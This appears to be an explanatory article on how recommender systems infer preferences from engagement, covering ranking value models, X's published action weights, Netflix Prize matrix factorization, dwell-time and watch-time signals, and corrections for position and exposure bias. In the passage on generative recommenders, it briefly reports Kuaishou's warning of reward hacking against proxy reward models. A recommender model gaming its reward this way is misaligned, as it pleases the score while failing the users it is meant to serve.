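# Recommender systems as large-scale preference inference from engagement

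## What recommenders predict and how their objectives changed

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person from far more than the person could ever look through. The items may be films, songs, products, news stories or posts by friends. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), and they choose much of what online shops show customers. Most users never tell these systems what they want, so the systems infer it from what people click, watch and skip. Billions of people use recommenders, which are probably the most widely deployed systems for learning preferences.

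Economists use the term *revealed preference* for a preference inferred from what a person does. A *stated preference* is one the person expresses when asked, for instance in a star rating or a survey. A user would hope to get *user value* from a feed, which is how far an item or a feed serves the user by the user's own considered judgement. Nobody observes user value directly, and neither kind of preference matches it exactly. People watch quarrels to the end and regret it, and they say in surveys that they want documentaries they never open. A recommender therefore has to optimize a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing wanted, and platforms have replaced their proxies several times over the past twenty years.

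### From candidates to an ordered feed

A large platform has too many items to run a compute-heavy prediction on each one, so it first gathers candidates with simpler methods, such as taking recent posts from accounts the person follows or items similar to those they liked last week. A ranking model then predicts how the person would react to each candidate, for example whether they would click or reply and how many seconds they would watch. These reactions are *engagement*, meaning any action a user takes on an item, including *dwell time* (how long the user stays on an item or page). A formula called the *value model* combines the predictions for each item into one score. The system sorts the candidates by score and applies a final round of filters.

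X's public code, *the algorithm*, divides the work this way for phone notifications. A "light ranker" narrows the initial pool, and a "heavy ranker" predicts the chance that the user will open and engage with what remains. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, gives rough numbers for the main feed: a few thousand posts gathered per request, 50 left after scoring, and 35 shown.

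The value model is usually a weighted sum. For a user $u$ and an item $i$,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \cdot P(a \mid u,i)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions, $P$ is the predicted probability of each, and $w_a$ is a weight that people at the platform choose. The best public account of how companies use such formulas is by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. It came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, among them staff of seven major platforms. Besides the core sum, they write, a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms, or weights that change with the context.

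In this invented example, three items compete for the top of one person's feed. The survey column shows the predicted chance that this person would call each item worth their time if asked.

| Item | Chance of a click | Seconds watched after a click | Expected watch time | Chance of a "worth your time" answer | Watch time + 20 × survey chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel clip | 0.30 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 24 |
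| Cooking lesson | 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 0.70 | 29 |
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 14 |

Ranking by clicks puts the quarrel first, then the photo, then the lesson. Ranking by expected watch time (the chance of a click times the seconds that follow it) moves the lesson ahead of the photo. Adding the survey term puts the lesson first, then the quarrel, then the photo. The predictions are the same in all three cases. Somebody chose the survey term's weight of 20 rather than deriving it from the data, so a "worth my time" answer predicted with certainty counts as much as 20 seconds of watching. At any weight below 7.5 the quarrel stays on top, and above about 53 the photo also passes the quarrel.

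### Four levels of objective

People often say that a platform "maximizes" engagement, and people at the platform often deny it. Both can be right, because a company has objectives at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues separate four:

- The company goal is a total that a team or the whole firm tries to raise, such as daily active users or revenue.
- The holdout goal is a team's target over 6 to 12 months. The team compares users who received its new features with a *holdout*, a random group that did not.
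- The launch test is an experiment of one or two weeks that informs the decision to release a change. Typical measures are changes in clicks, in impressions (items shown) and in some score of quality.
- The ranking formula is the value model itself, with terms such as the predicted probability that this user clicks on this item.

The levels are only loosely connected. Many companies care most about *retention*, whether and how often users come back. But a ranking formula needs a score for each item at the moment of ranking, and future visits can't provide one. Engineers therefore look for the weights on clicks, likes and time spent that would bring the most people back, and Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can test only a small fraction of the possible weights. Logs of past behaviour allow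 more precise estimates, but unrecorded differences between users and between sessions bias them.

### Star ratings and squared error

The objective was simpler when recommenders predicted star ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail service, released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict a hidden set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Its own system had an error of about 0.95 stars, and the team that won in 2009 reduced this to about 0.86.

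The workhorse of the contest was matrix factorization, which three members of the winning team, Koren, Bell and Volinsky, explained in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, nearly all of it empty. The method gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$, gives each film $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length, and predicts the rating as

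$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how far this user tends to rate above or below it, and $b_i$ is how far this film tends to. The last term multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which measures how well the film fits the user. Say the average is 3.6, the film runs 0.4 above it, the user rates 0.2 below it, and the lists are (1.0, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.6). The prediction is then 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.3) = 4.3 stars. No one tells the system what the entries stand for. It finds them by minimizing

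$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \left[(r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\|p_u\|^2 + \|q_i\|^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)\right]$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the actual rating. The part after $\lambda$ penalizes large numbers, so that the model does not simply memorize the few ratings it has.

A star rating is a stated preference, so the Netflix Prize rewarded predicting what people would say about films, which is different from choosing what to recommend to them. The error measure covered only films that people had chosen and rated, and an error on a film somebody would never watch again counted as much as an error on a favourite. Amatriain and Basilico of Netflix wrote in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* (2012) that the company never put the full winning blend of models into production, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering. By then Netflix was streaming,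 and it could see what its members played and where they stopped.

### From ratings to behaviour

Behavioural data is far more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky worked with viewing records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, which contained no ratings. A zero in these records is ambiguous because the household may have disliked the programme or may have had no *exposure* to it, meaning that nobody there ever saw it on offer. An hour of viewing is also ambiguous, since the viewer may have been asleep.

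They split each record into a preference and a confidence. Let $r_{ui}$ be the amount of watching, with 1 for one full viewing and 2 for two. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if $r_{ui}$ is above zero, and otherwise 0. The confidence is $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$, and $\alpha = 40$ worked well in their tests. With $x_u$ and $y_i$ as the short lists of numbers for user and programme, the model minimizes

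$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u \cdot y_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right)$$

This time the sum runs over every pair of user and programme, including pairs with no viewing. One full viewing gives a confidence of 41 and a second raises it to 81, while a programme the household never watched counts as a dislike with a confidence of 1. More watching raises the confidence that the person likes the programme, but doesn't measure how much they like it. The formula assumes that people like what they watch and can't test that assumption.

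The choice of which behaviour to count mattered a great deal for online video. A click records a decision about a title and a thumbnail, made before the viewer has seen any of the video. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to a combination of clicks and watch time, and its engineers later built watch time in seconds into the training formula. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 account by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, who said that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. This is a company's report on its own decision and deserves some caution, but it shows how short-term clicks and long-term retention can move in opposite directions. YouTube would have rejected the change if it had relied on clicks in a two-week launch test, but would have kept it after a long comparison based on retention. In the invented feed, the move from clicks to watch time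 lifts the cooking lesson above the photo and leaves the quarrel in the same position.

### Weighted sums of many predicted actions

Social networks had more kinds of behaviour to predict. Twitter and Instagram both moved in 2016 from a *reverse-chronological feed* (posts from followed accounts, newest first) to ranking by predicted engagement, and they then had to decide how much a reply should count relative to a like. The common view at the 2024 workshop was that more "active" engagement does more for retention, so that a long comment helps more than a short one, a repost with text more than a bare repost, and a bookmark or a follow more than a brief view. Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions", which put heavy weights on comments and reshares, relied on a similar assumption.

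Platforms seldom publish the weights they give to different kinds of engagement, but Twitter did in spring 2023, when it released part of its code. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays what the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found in one of the files. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75. The company soon revised the file, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The revised list, which the social-media vendor PostEverywhere reproduces, has 13.5 for a reply, half the earlier figure. The public code then fell out of date, despite Elon Musk's promise to keep it current, until X published a new version in January 2026. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered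 Algorithm Code* describes the new version's main model, Phoenix, as predicting a user's interests from the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

X released the weights in August 2026, as part of a codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. In the table below, the 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere. The positive figures for 2026 come from Hutchinson (2026), who relays Business Insider's reading of the code in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, and the negative ones come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

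| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote, or share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (any negative feedback) | −43 |
| Mute / block | – | −59 / −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Business Today has 8 for a follow, which looks like a slip, since 4 is eight times the weight of a like.

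JOPR points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that the formula doesn't count likes or reports already given. The claim that circulated in August, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore a misreading. Suppose the model predicts a 1 in 20 chance that a viewer likes a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same viewer reports it. The like then adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234, so they nearly cancel. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. The drop in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 also does not prove that replies matter less to the feed than they did in 2023, because a different model now predicts the probabilities that the weights multiply.

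X then adjusts the sum to get the final score. In JOPR's reading, it multiplies the score by 0.625 for a second post from the same author and by 0.75 for a post from an account the viewer does not follow.

Staff also change weights when they dislike the content a proxy promotes. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, on "ragebait", posts that provoke anger in order to draw reactions. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest reason users saw ragebait, because angry replies brought people more of it. To reduce it, X kept the reply term and raised its weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but JOPR finds that the code adds 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, a fourfold increase. Bier also claimed that ragebait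 fell by an order of magnitude, without giving data.

Outsiders who follow the code see the weights change every few weeks. Mick, a user who reads each release with a language model's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the "not interested" penalty has risen four times since August, from 43.2 to 55.72. Nobody seems to have checked this reading. If it is right, the penalty has still fallen relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79, because the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios matter in a weighted sum, so doubling every weight would leave the feed unchanged.

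All of X's published weights apply to user actions, but other platforms also include satisfaction terms based on what users say. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used *item-level surveys*, which are questions about one particular item, and YouTube published a ranker in 2019 that predicts survey answers alongside clicks and watch time. Only a small fraction of users see these questions, so the platform trains a model on their answers and predicts an answer for everyone else. This prediction has its own weight in the sum, like the survey chance in the invented feed. Stated preference, which was the whole objective in the Netflix Prize, is now one of many terms.

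### Generative recommenders

Since 2025 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has been replacing separate candidate-gathering and ranking stages with a single model, called a generative recommender. Much like a language model, it takes the user's history as a sequence and produces the next items piece by piece.

A model that only learns to continue past sequences will imitate what people engaged with under the previous system. To go beyond imitation, Kuaishou's engineers borrowed *preference alignment* from language models. A *reward model* scores the lists that the recommender generates, and further training makes high-scoring lists more likely. *OneRec* (2025), the first paper of the series, compared a model with one billion parameters before and after this training. The mean of its main watch-time metric rose from 0.0991 to 0.1025, a gain smaller than the reported spread. The maximum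 rose more clearly, from 0.1529 to 0.1933. Direct preference optimization, a standard method for language models, raised the same mean to 0.1014 and slightly lowered the scores for likes and follows, but these differences are also within the spread. The "preference" here is a revealed one, since every metric in the comparison measures watching or some other interaction.

The live tests were similar. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week experiment on 5% of traffic, which mainly measured the time users stay in the app and "7-day lifetime", a short-run measure of retention. The generative model alone, already tuned to user preferences by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), roughly matched the complex system it was meant to replace, with stay time up by 0.01% on Kuaishou's main app and 0.06% on its Lite version. When a reward model also picked among the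 generated candidates, stay time rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and 7-day lifetime by 0.05% and 0.08%, so most of the improvement came with this extra selection. These are sizeable effects at Kuaishou, where a 0.1% gain in stay time is statistically significant.

A reward model is itself a learned proxy. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists "potential reward hacking due to proxy reward signals" among the limits of relying on reward models alone. Reward hacking means that a system finds outputs that score well without delivering what the score was supposed to measure. The second version adds feedback from real users, and the report says stay time rose by another 0.467% and 0.741%. This feedback narrows the gap between the reward model's predictions and what users do, but not the gap between what users do and what serves them, since the headline result is still time in the app.

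By July 2026, the objective could also be added after training. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), tested on data from Kuaishou's live-streaming service, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the reward while the model generates candidates. Both this method and reinforcement learning shifted the candidates toward what the paper calls business objectives, and different rewards led to distinctly different behaviour. Someone at the platform still has to choose the rewards and how much each should count, as someone chose the 20 in the invented feed.

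## What clicks, dwell time and watch time say about satisfaction

Each weight in a value model rests on a guess about what an action means. People click on an item because it is good, but also because its title overpromises, because it is at the top of the screen, out of habit, or by accident. Likes are ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a like on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, which could be for the awards, the artist or her dress. Engagement is therefore best treated as a measurement with several causes, only one of which is user value. Some actions are much better evidence of that value than others.

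### What a click is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an action should change an estimate of value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the items in some class satisfy the people who open them. Users click on a satisfying item with probability 0.10. The other items have more tempting titles, and users click on them with probability 0.15. Then

$$P(\text{satisfies} \mid \text{click}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.10}{0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.04}{0.13} \approx 0.31$$

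So a click lowers the chance of satisfaction from 40% to 31%, and ranking this class by clicks would push the satisfying items down. Now suppose the platform also records whether the person stays for more than 30 seconds, which happens with probability 0.8 on a satisfying item and 0.3 on a luring one. A long stay after the click raises the chance to 54%:

$$\frac{0.31 \times 0.8}{0.31 \times 0.8 + 0.69 \times 0.3} \approx 0.54$$

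A short stay lowers the chance of satisfaction to 11%. Not clicking at all gives the platform almost no information, since it moves the chance only from 40% to 41%. In web search, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues discuss "good abandonment", where a searcher is satisfied without clicking on any result.

The calculation depends on how satisfied and dissatisfied people behave. A click log records clicks and dwell times but not satisfaction, so researchers have to get ratings from users or paid judges, or make an assumption about who was satisfied.

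Analysts using logs can also misjudge what a user was responding to. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The categories users had chosen matched what they opened better than chance, but covered only part of what they opened most. Where the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, the list contained the clicked article 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for a baseline built from the same day's candidates. Many readers had reached articles through headlines, notifications or other parts of the app, so their clicks may well reflect interest in the article but are poor evidence about the recommendations.

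### Dwell-time thresholds

Search engines have long counted a click as satisfied if the searcher stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) trace this rule to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues, who collected searchers' own ratings through a browser plug-in. Kim's team tested dwell time on ten days of logs from a large search engine. At least two judges estimated whether each click had satisfied the searcher, using the searcher's previous and next queries as context. The judges counted 82.8% of clicks as satisfied, so the team cut the sample to 3,204 clicks, half of them satisfied.

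A classifier that used only dwell time predicted satisfaction correctly 56.8% of the time. One that left out dwell time but used the query's topic, the page's topic and reading level, and some measures of query difficulty reached 73.7%. Adding raw dwell time to it made no significant difference, but comparing each stay with the typical stays of satisfied and dissatisfied visitors to similar pages raised accuracy to about 81%. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms and left dissatisfied, according to the judges, while another needed only 19 seconds to find out what to serve with chicken parm.

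Kim and colleagues also estimated how long a searcher has to stay on a page before satisfaction is more likely than dissatisfaction. They used a larger set of clicks and counted a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then reworded the query. The threshold was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and more than 200 for difficult ones.

These figures don't show that 30 seconds was five times too short, partly because the larger set was half satisfied and half dissatisfied clicks. In ordinary traffic, most clicks satisfy, so a much shorter stay is enough to make satisfaction more likely than not. Dwell time was also measured differently. A search engine records only the click and the visitor's next action on its own pages, so its dwell time includes everything the visitor does elsewhere in between. In an example from *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level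 Satisfaction Prediction*, the same visit lasts 145 seconds as measured by the search engine and 40 seconds as measured in the browser.

A dwell-time threshold taken from search would probably do worse in news, where a reader can finish a short bulletin in ten seconds and be satisfied. The app Park studied couldn't apply one anyway, because its click log records that someone opened an article but not how long they read.

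### Predicting expected watch time

Video platforms usually predict how many seconds a user will watch instead of setting a threshold. In 2016, YouTube's Covington, Adams and Sargin published a way to do this with logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each time the site shows a video, it creates a training example labeled 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* describes the weighting, in which a clicked example has a weight equal to the number of seconds watched and an unclicked one has a weight of 1.

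To see why this works, take $N$ showings that look identical to the model, of which users clicked $k$ and watched for times $T_1, \dots, T_k$. The model gives all of them the same probability $p$, and training picks the $p$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log p \;-\; (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-c}$$

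where $E[T]$ is the average watch time per showing, with zero for the unclicked ones, and $c = k/N$ is the click rate. As Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, explain, YouTube's click rate is around 1%, so the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are nearly the expected watch time. With 1,000 showings and 10 clicks of 200 seconds each, the odds are 2,000/990 = 2.02, and the true average is 2 seconds.

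The approximation fails at high click rates, where it favours the items people click on most. Suppose the quarrel clip in the invented feed held its viewers for 48 seconds instead of 60. Its expected watch time would be 14.4 seconds, just below the cooking lesson's 15. But the odds would be 20.6 for the quarrel (14.4/0.7) and 17.6 for the lesson (15/0.85), so the quarrel would rank first.

Full-screen apps such as Kuaishou start each video automatically, so there is no click to predict. Zhan and colleagues, who worked at Kuaishou, instead gave the label 1 to the longest 40% of views. In their tests, a model trained with these labels put pairs of videos in the right order slightly more often than a model that predicted watch time in seconds, but its average error was more than twice as large (65.7 against 28.2).

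Autoplay also changes what watch time measures. A video that starts by itself accumulates watch time from people who are looking away or haven't yet decided to leave. A weight on watch time that made sense before autoplay was added may be wrong afterward, even though the log column has the same name.

### Correcting for video length

Longer videos collect more watch time because there is more to watch. Zhan and colleagues confirmed this in more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou, and found that the app shifted toward showing longer videos over 11 months.

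"Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation" treats a video's length as a cause of two things. Length affects how long people watch, which a good prediction should take into account. It also affects which videos people see, because a system that ranks by watch time favours long ones. The paper calls this second effect duration bias. Long videos then supply more of the training data and, in weighted logistic regression, also get larger weights. The next model therefore fits them better than short ones and can favour them even more.

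The correction sorts the training views into equal-sized groups by video length and replaces the seconds watched with the view's rank within its group. A 20-second view might be longer than 80% of the views of half-minute clips but only 30% of the views of five-minute videos. A single model learns to predict the rank, which the system converts back into seconds using the group's distribution of watch times. About 30 groups worked best, since with more groups, each has too few views to estimate that distribution.

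In a 24-hour live test with more than 15 million users in each group, the corrected model raised total watch time by 0.746% over the model that predicted seconds directly. Weighted logistic regression raised it by 0.184%. A typical improvement at Kuaishou was about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Kuaishou adopted the method.

That is good evidence that the old predictions were distorted, but the test did not measure satisfaction. The last step also converts ranks back into seconds, so a five-minute video with a middling rank can still outscore a half-minute clip that almost everyone finished. The objective still favours longer videos, and the correction only makes the system better at optimising that objective. Work on the prediction problem has continued, and *DADF* (2026), a framework for removing bias from watch-time predictions, cites several earlier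 attempts published between 2022 and 2025.

### Estimating value from one anchor signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to estimate whether users valued Twitter's recommended notifications, using three days of data covering millions of users. Their model represents whether the user values a notification as an unobserved yes-or-no variable $V$, and they estimate $P(V=1 \mid \text{all the user's actions})$. To tie $V$ to the data, they need an *anchor*, an action whose relation to value they are willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

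A simplified calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what the anchor does. Suppose half of all notifications have no value to their recipients, and users press the button only on those. If they press it on 1% of all notifications, they press it on 2% of the worthless ones. If they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications they retweet, then 0.4/2 = 20% of the retweeted ones were worthless and 80% had value. The modellers chose the figure of one half. A different figure would spread out or compress the scores without changing their order.

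The full model requires three things of the anchor:

- Whether people press it depends on value, whatever else they did.
- No other action depends on the press.
- Once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks or opens carry no further information about value.

The method also requires a map of which actions lead to which, since nobody can reply to a tweet without first opening it. When Milli and colleagues treated all actions as independent given value, most of the estimated probabilities came out below zero. A second version included the necessary steps but no link from clicking or opening to the "See less often" button, and most actions wrongly appeared to be evidence that the user didn't value the notification. This happened because people often look at a notification before they reject it, so those who click also press "See less often" more. The table shows the estimated probability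 that a user values a notification, given one action, compared with a starting value of 0.5.

| Action | Without the link to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Stay over 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stay over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

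The full model also captures combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long session in the app is strong evidence of value if the user arrived by tapping the notification on the phone's home screen (0.906), but not if the user was already in the app and clicked it in the notifications tab (0.641).

The figure for clicks seems to contradict the Bayesian example, where a click was evidence against value, but it depends heavily on an assumption. To estimate how often people click on valued and worthless notifications, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Say people click on 10% of the random notifications and 15% of the chosen ones. Worthless notifications then have a click rate of 10%, valued ones must have 20% to bring the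 average up to 15%, and a click on a chosen notification raises the chance that it is valued from 50% to 67%. With this method, value will appear to attract clicks whenever the chosen notifications get more clicks than the random ones, but an algorithm that had learned to pick worthless notifications that attract clicks would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call the step a heuristic that needs care.

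A biased anchor would cause more widespread errors, because the model uses it to infer what every other action means. Some people may press "See less often" on a topic they care about but have had enough of that day, and the model would count those notifications as worthless. The opposite error seems more worrying for these methods. Someone who enjoys a quarrel in the moment and regrets it later has no reason to press the button, so the model would score the quarrel as valuable. Researchers could not detect either error from the log. A positive anchor isn't obviously safer, since Twitter users also favourited tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

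The researchers confirmed that the estimates came out in a sensible order. They recommended comparing the scores with survey answers but did not do so in the paper. Until someone does, the 0.991 for a 20-second stay deserves some suspicion, because the search researchers found raw dwell time a poor guide to their judges' verdicts.

### Effort and motive

The practitioners at the 2024 workshop, who favoured "active" engagement, also ranked a reaction above a plain like, and the length of a stay above a bare record that the user saw the item. The ranking that Cunningham and colleagues report concerns retention, not satisfaction. The Twitter model's ranking is broadly similar, with replies and retweets well above clicks. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither ranking comes from asking users whether an item was worth their time. The effort a user makes also doesn't show whether they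 approve or are angry, because a furious reply may take longer to write than a grateful one.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the errors lean towards quick emotional reactions. These are more frequent than considered reactions and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained on behaviour will mostly learn them. This is a position paper without new measurements, and its argument depends on models of conflicting preferences within one person.

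*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the motives behind people's actions directly. The model writes down what a person did, groups observations that recur or conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process on those proposals to reach broader ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored these inferences 1.17 on average for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method. The inferences scored slightly lower than the earlier method on accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. In a second test, 12 people let the system observe their computers for at least four days, then rated actions that an AI agent proposed for them. With the inferred motives, the agent met their underlying needs significantly better and was just as useful for the immediate task. The system had far more information than a feed has, because it could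 use days of screenshots from across each person's computer use.

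## Correcting for position and exposure

A click also depends on whether the user saw the item. *Position bias* is the effect of an item's place in the list on its clicks, since people look at the top of a page more than the bottom. *Exposure bias* arises because items the system chooses not to show can't get clicks. *Selection bias* arises because users choose what to watch or rate, so the recorded ratings are an unrepresentative sample. The cooking lesson in the invented feed might get few clicks because it came ninth (position bias) or because most users never received it (exposure bias). Its average star rating might be too high because only keen cooks opened it (selection bias).

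The interface affects which bias matters most. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform where each video fills the screen and plays automatically. Users at least glance at nearly everything the app recommends, so position bias should be small. But a typical user gets about 400 videos a day from a pool of billions, so exposure bias is severe.

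### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The usual correction starts from the *examination model*, in which a user clicks on an item only after seeing it and finding it relevant. Let $p$ be the propensity, here the probability that the user saw the item, and let $r$ be the probability that someone who sees it clicks. Then

$$P(\text{click}) = p \cdot r$$

Suppose a page shows two items 1,000 times each. Users see the top item 90% of the time and click it 90 times. They see the lower item 30% of the time and click it 45 times. The top item gets twice as many clicks, but users see it about 900 times and the lower item only about 300 times. The click rates per view are about 90/900 = 0.10 and 45/300 = 0.15, so the lower item is better.

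*Inverse-propensity scoring* does the same for a log in which an item appeared in many different positions. It divides each click by the propensity of that showing. With $c_n = 1$ for a click on showing $n$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate over $N$ showings is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{c_n}{p_n}$$

The expected value of $c_n$ is $p_n r$, so each term has the expected value $p_n r / p_n = r$, and so does the average. The estimator is therefore unbiased, provided that the propensities are correct and none of them is zero. The price is a higher variance, which for a single showing is

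$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_n}{p_n}\right) = \frac{p_n r\,(1 - p_n r)}{p_n^2} = \frac{r}{p_n} - r^2$$

As the propensity shrinks, the first term grows without limit. In the example, the standard error after 1,000 showings is 0.010 for the top item and 0.022 for the lower one, so the difference of 0.05 is only about twice its standard error. If users saw the lower item 1% of the time, the log would contain one or two clicks on it, each counted as 100 clicks, and the standard error would be 0.12.

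### Tests on search results and ratings

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) trained a search ranker on clicks weighted in this way. They first simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection of queries with documents rated by human judges. The simulated searchers looked at the result in position $k$ with probability $1/k$ and clicked on 10% of the irrelevant results they saw, so about a third of all clicks were mistakes. A ranker trained on the raw clicks barely improved with more data, because more data does not remove a bias. The weighted ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on the judges' ratings. With little data, the ranker trained on raw clicks performed better, as expected from the variance formula.

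They then tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks. To compare two rankers, they merged the results into one list and checked whose results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 queries, lost 48 and tied 83 against the existing hand-tuned ranker. Against a ranker trained on raw clicks, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences are statistically significant, although they come from a few hundred queries on one site.

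Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied the same weighting to ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases researchers see the outcome only for people who got the treatment. In one experiment, they filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed 5% of it, with high ratings much more likely to be visible. They tested one predictor that gave five stars to some films that deserved one, and another that gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but averaging over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173. The order reversed because most of the one-star ratings were hidden. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

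They also trained matrix factorization with weighted errors on two sets of real ratings. The training data were ratings of items people had picked themselves, and the test data were ratings of items chosen at random.

| Data | Mean squared error, unweighted | Mean squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Songs on Yahoo (15,400 users) | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats in a mock online shop (290 users) | 1.202 | 1.093 |

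The gain for songs may be partly due to extra information. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the song propensities using a small sample of the random ratings, which the unweighted method did not use. For coats they had no such sample, and the gain was much smaller.

### Estimating propensities

A platform that chooses at random what to show knows the propensities exactly. Otherwise it has to estimate them, and a small experiment is usually enough. For seven days on a live search engine, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 positions. If the same result gets clicks from 20% of searchers at the top and 4% in eighth place, searchers are a fifth as likely to look at eighth place. Only the ratios matter, as with the weights in a value model. In the experiment, searchers were about 12% as likely to see the lowest positions as the top one.

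For ratings, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule to find how likely people are to rate an item they would give $s$ stars:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(s)}$$

Suppose people rate 5% of all items, and five-star ratings make up 20% of the ratings they volunteer but only 5% when they rate random items. The propensity of a five-star rating, meaning the chance that someone who would give an item five stars actually rates it, is then 0.2 × 0.05/0.05 = 0.2. If one-star ratings make up 6% of volunteered ratings and 50% of random ones, their propensity is 0.006. Each volunteered one-star rating therefore has to count as about 167 ratings, and each five-star rating as 5. Without a random sample, a platform can predict propensities from recorded facts such as the user's age or whether the shop promoted the item. This goes wrong if something unrecorded,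 such as a friend's recommendation, affects both the choice and the rating.

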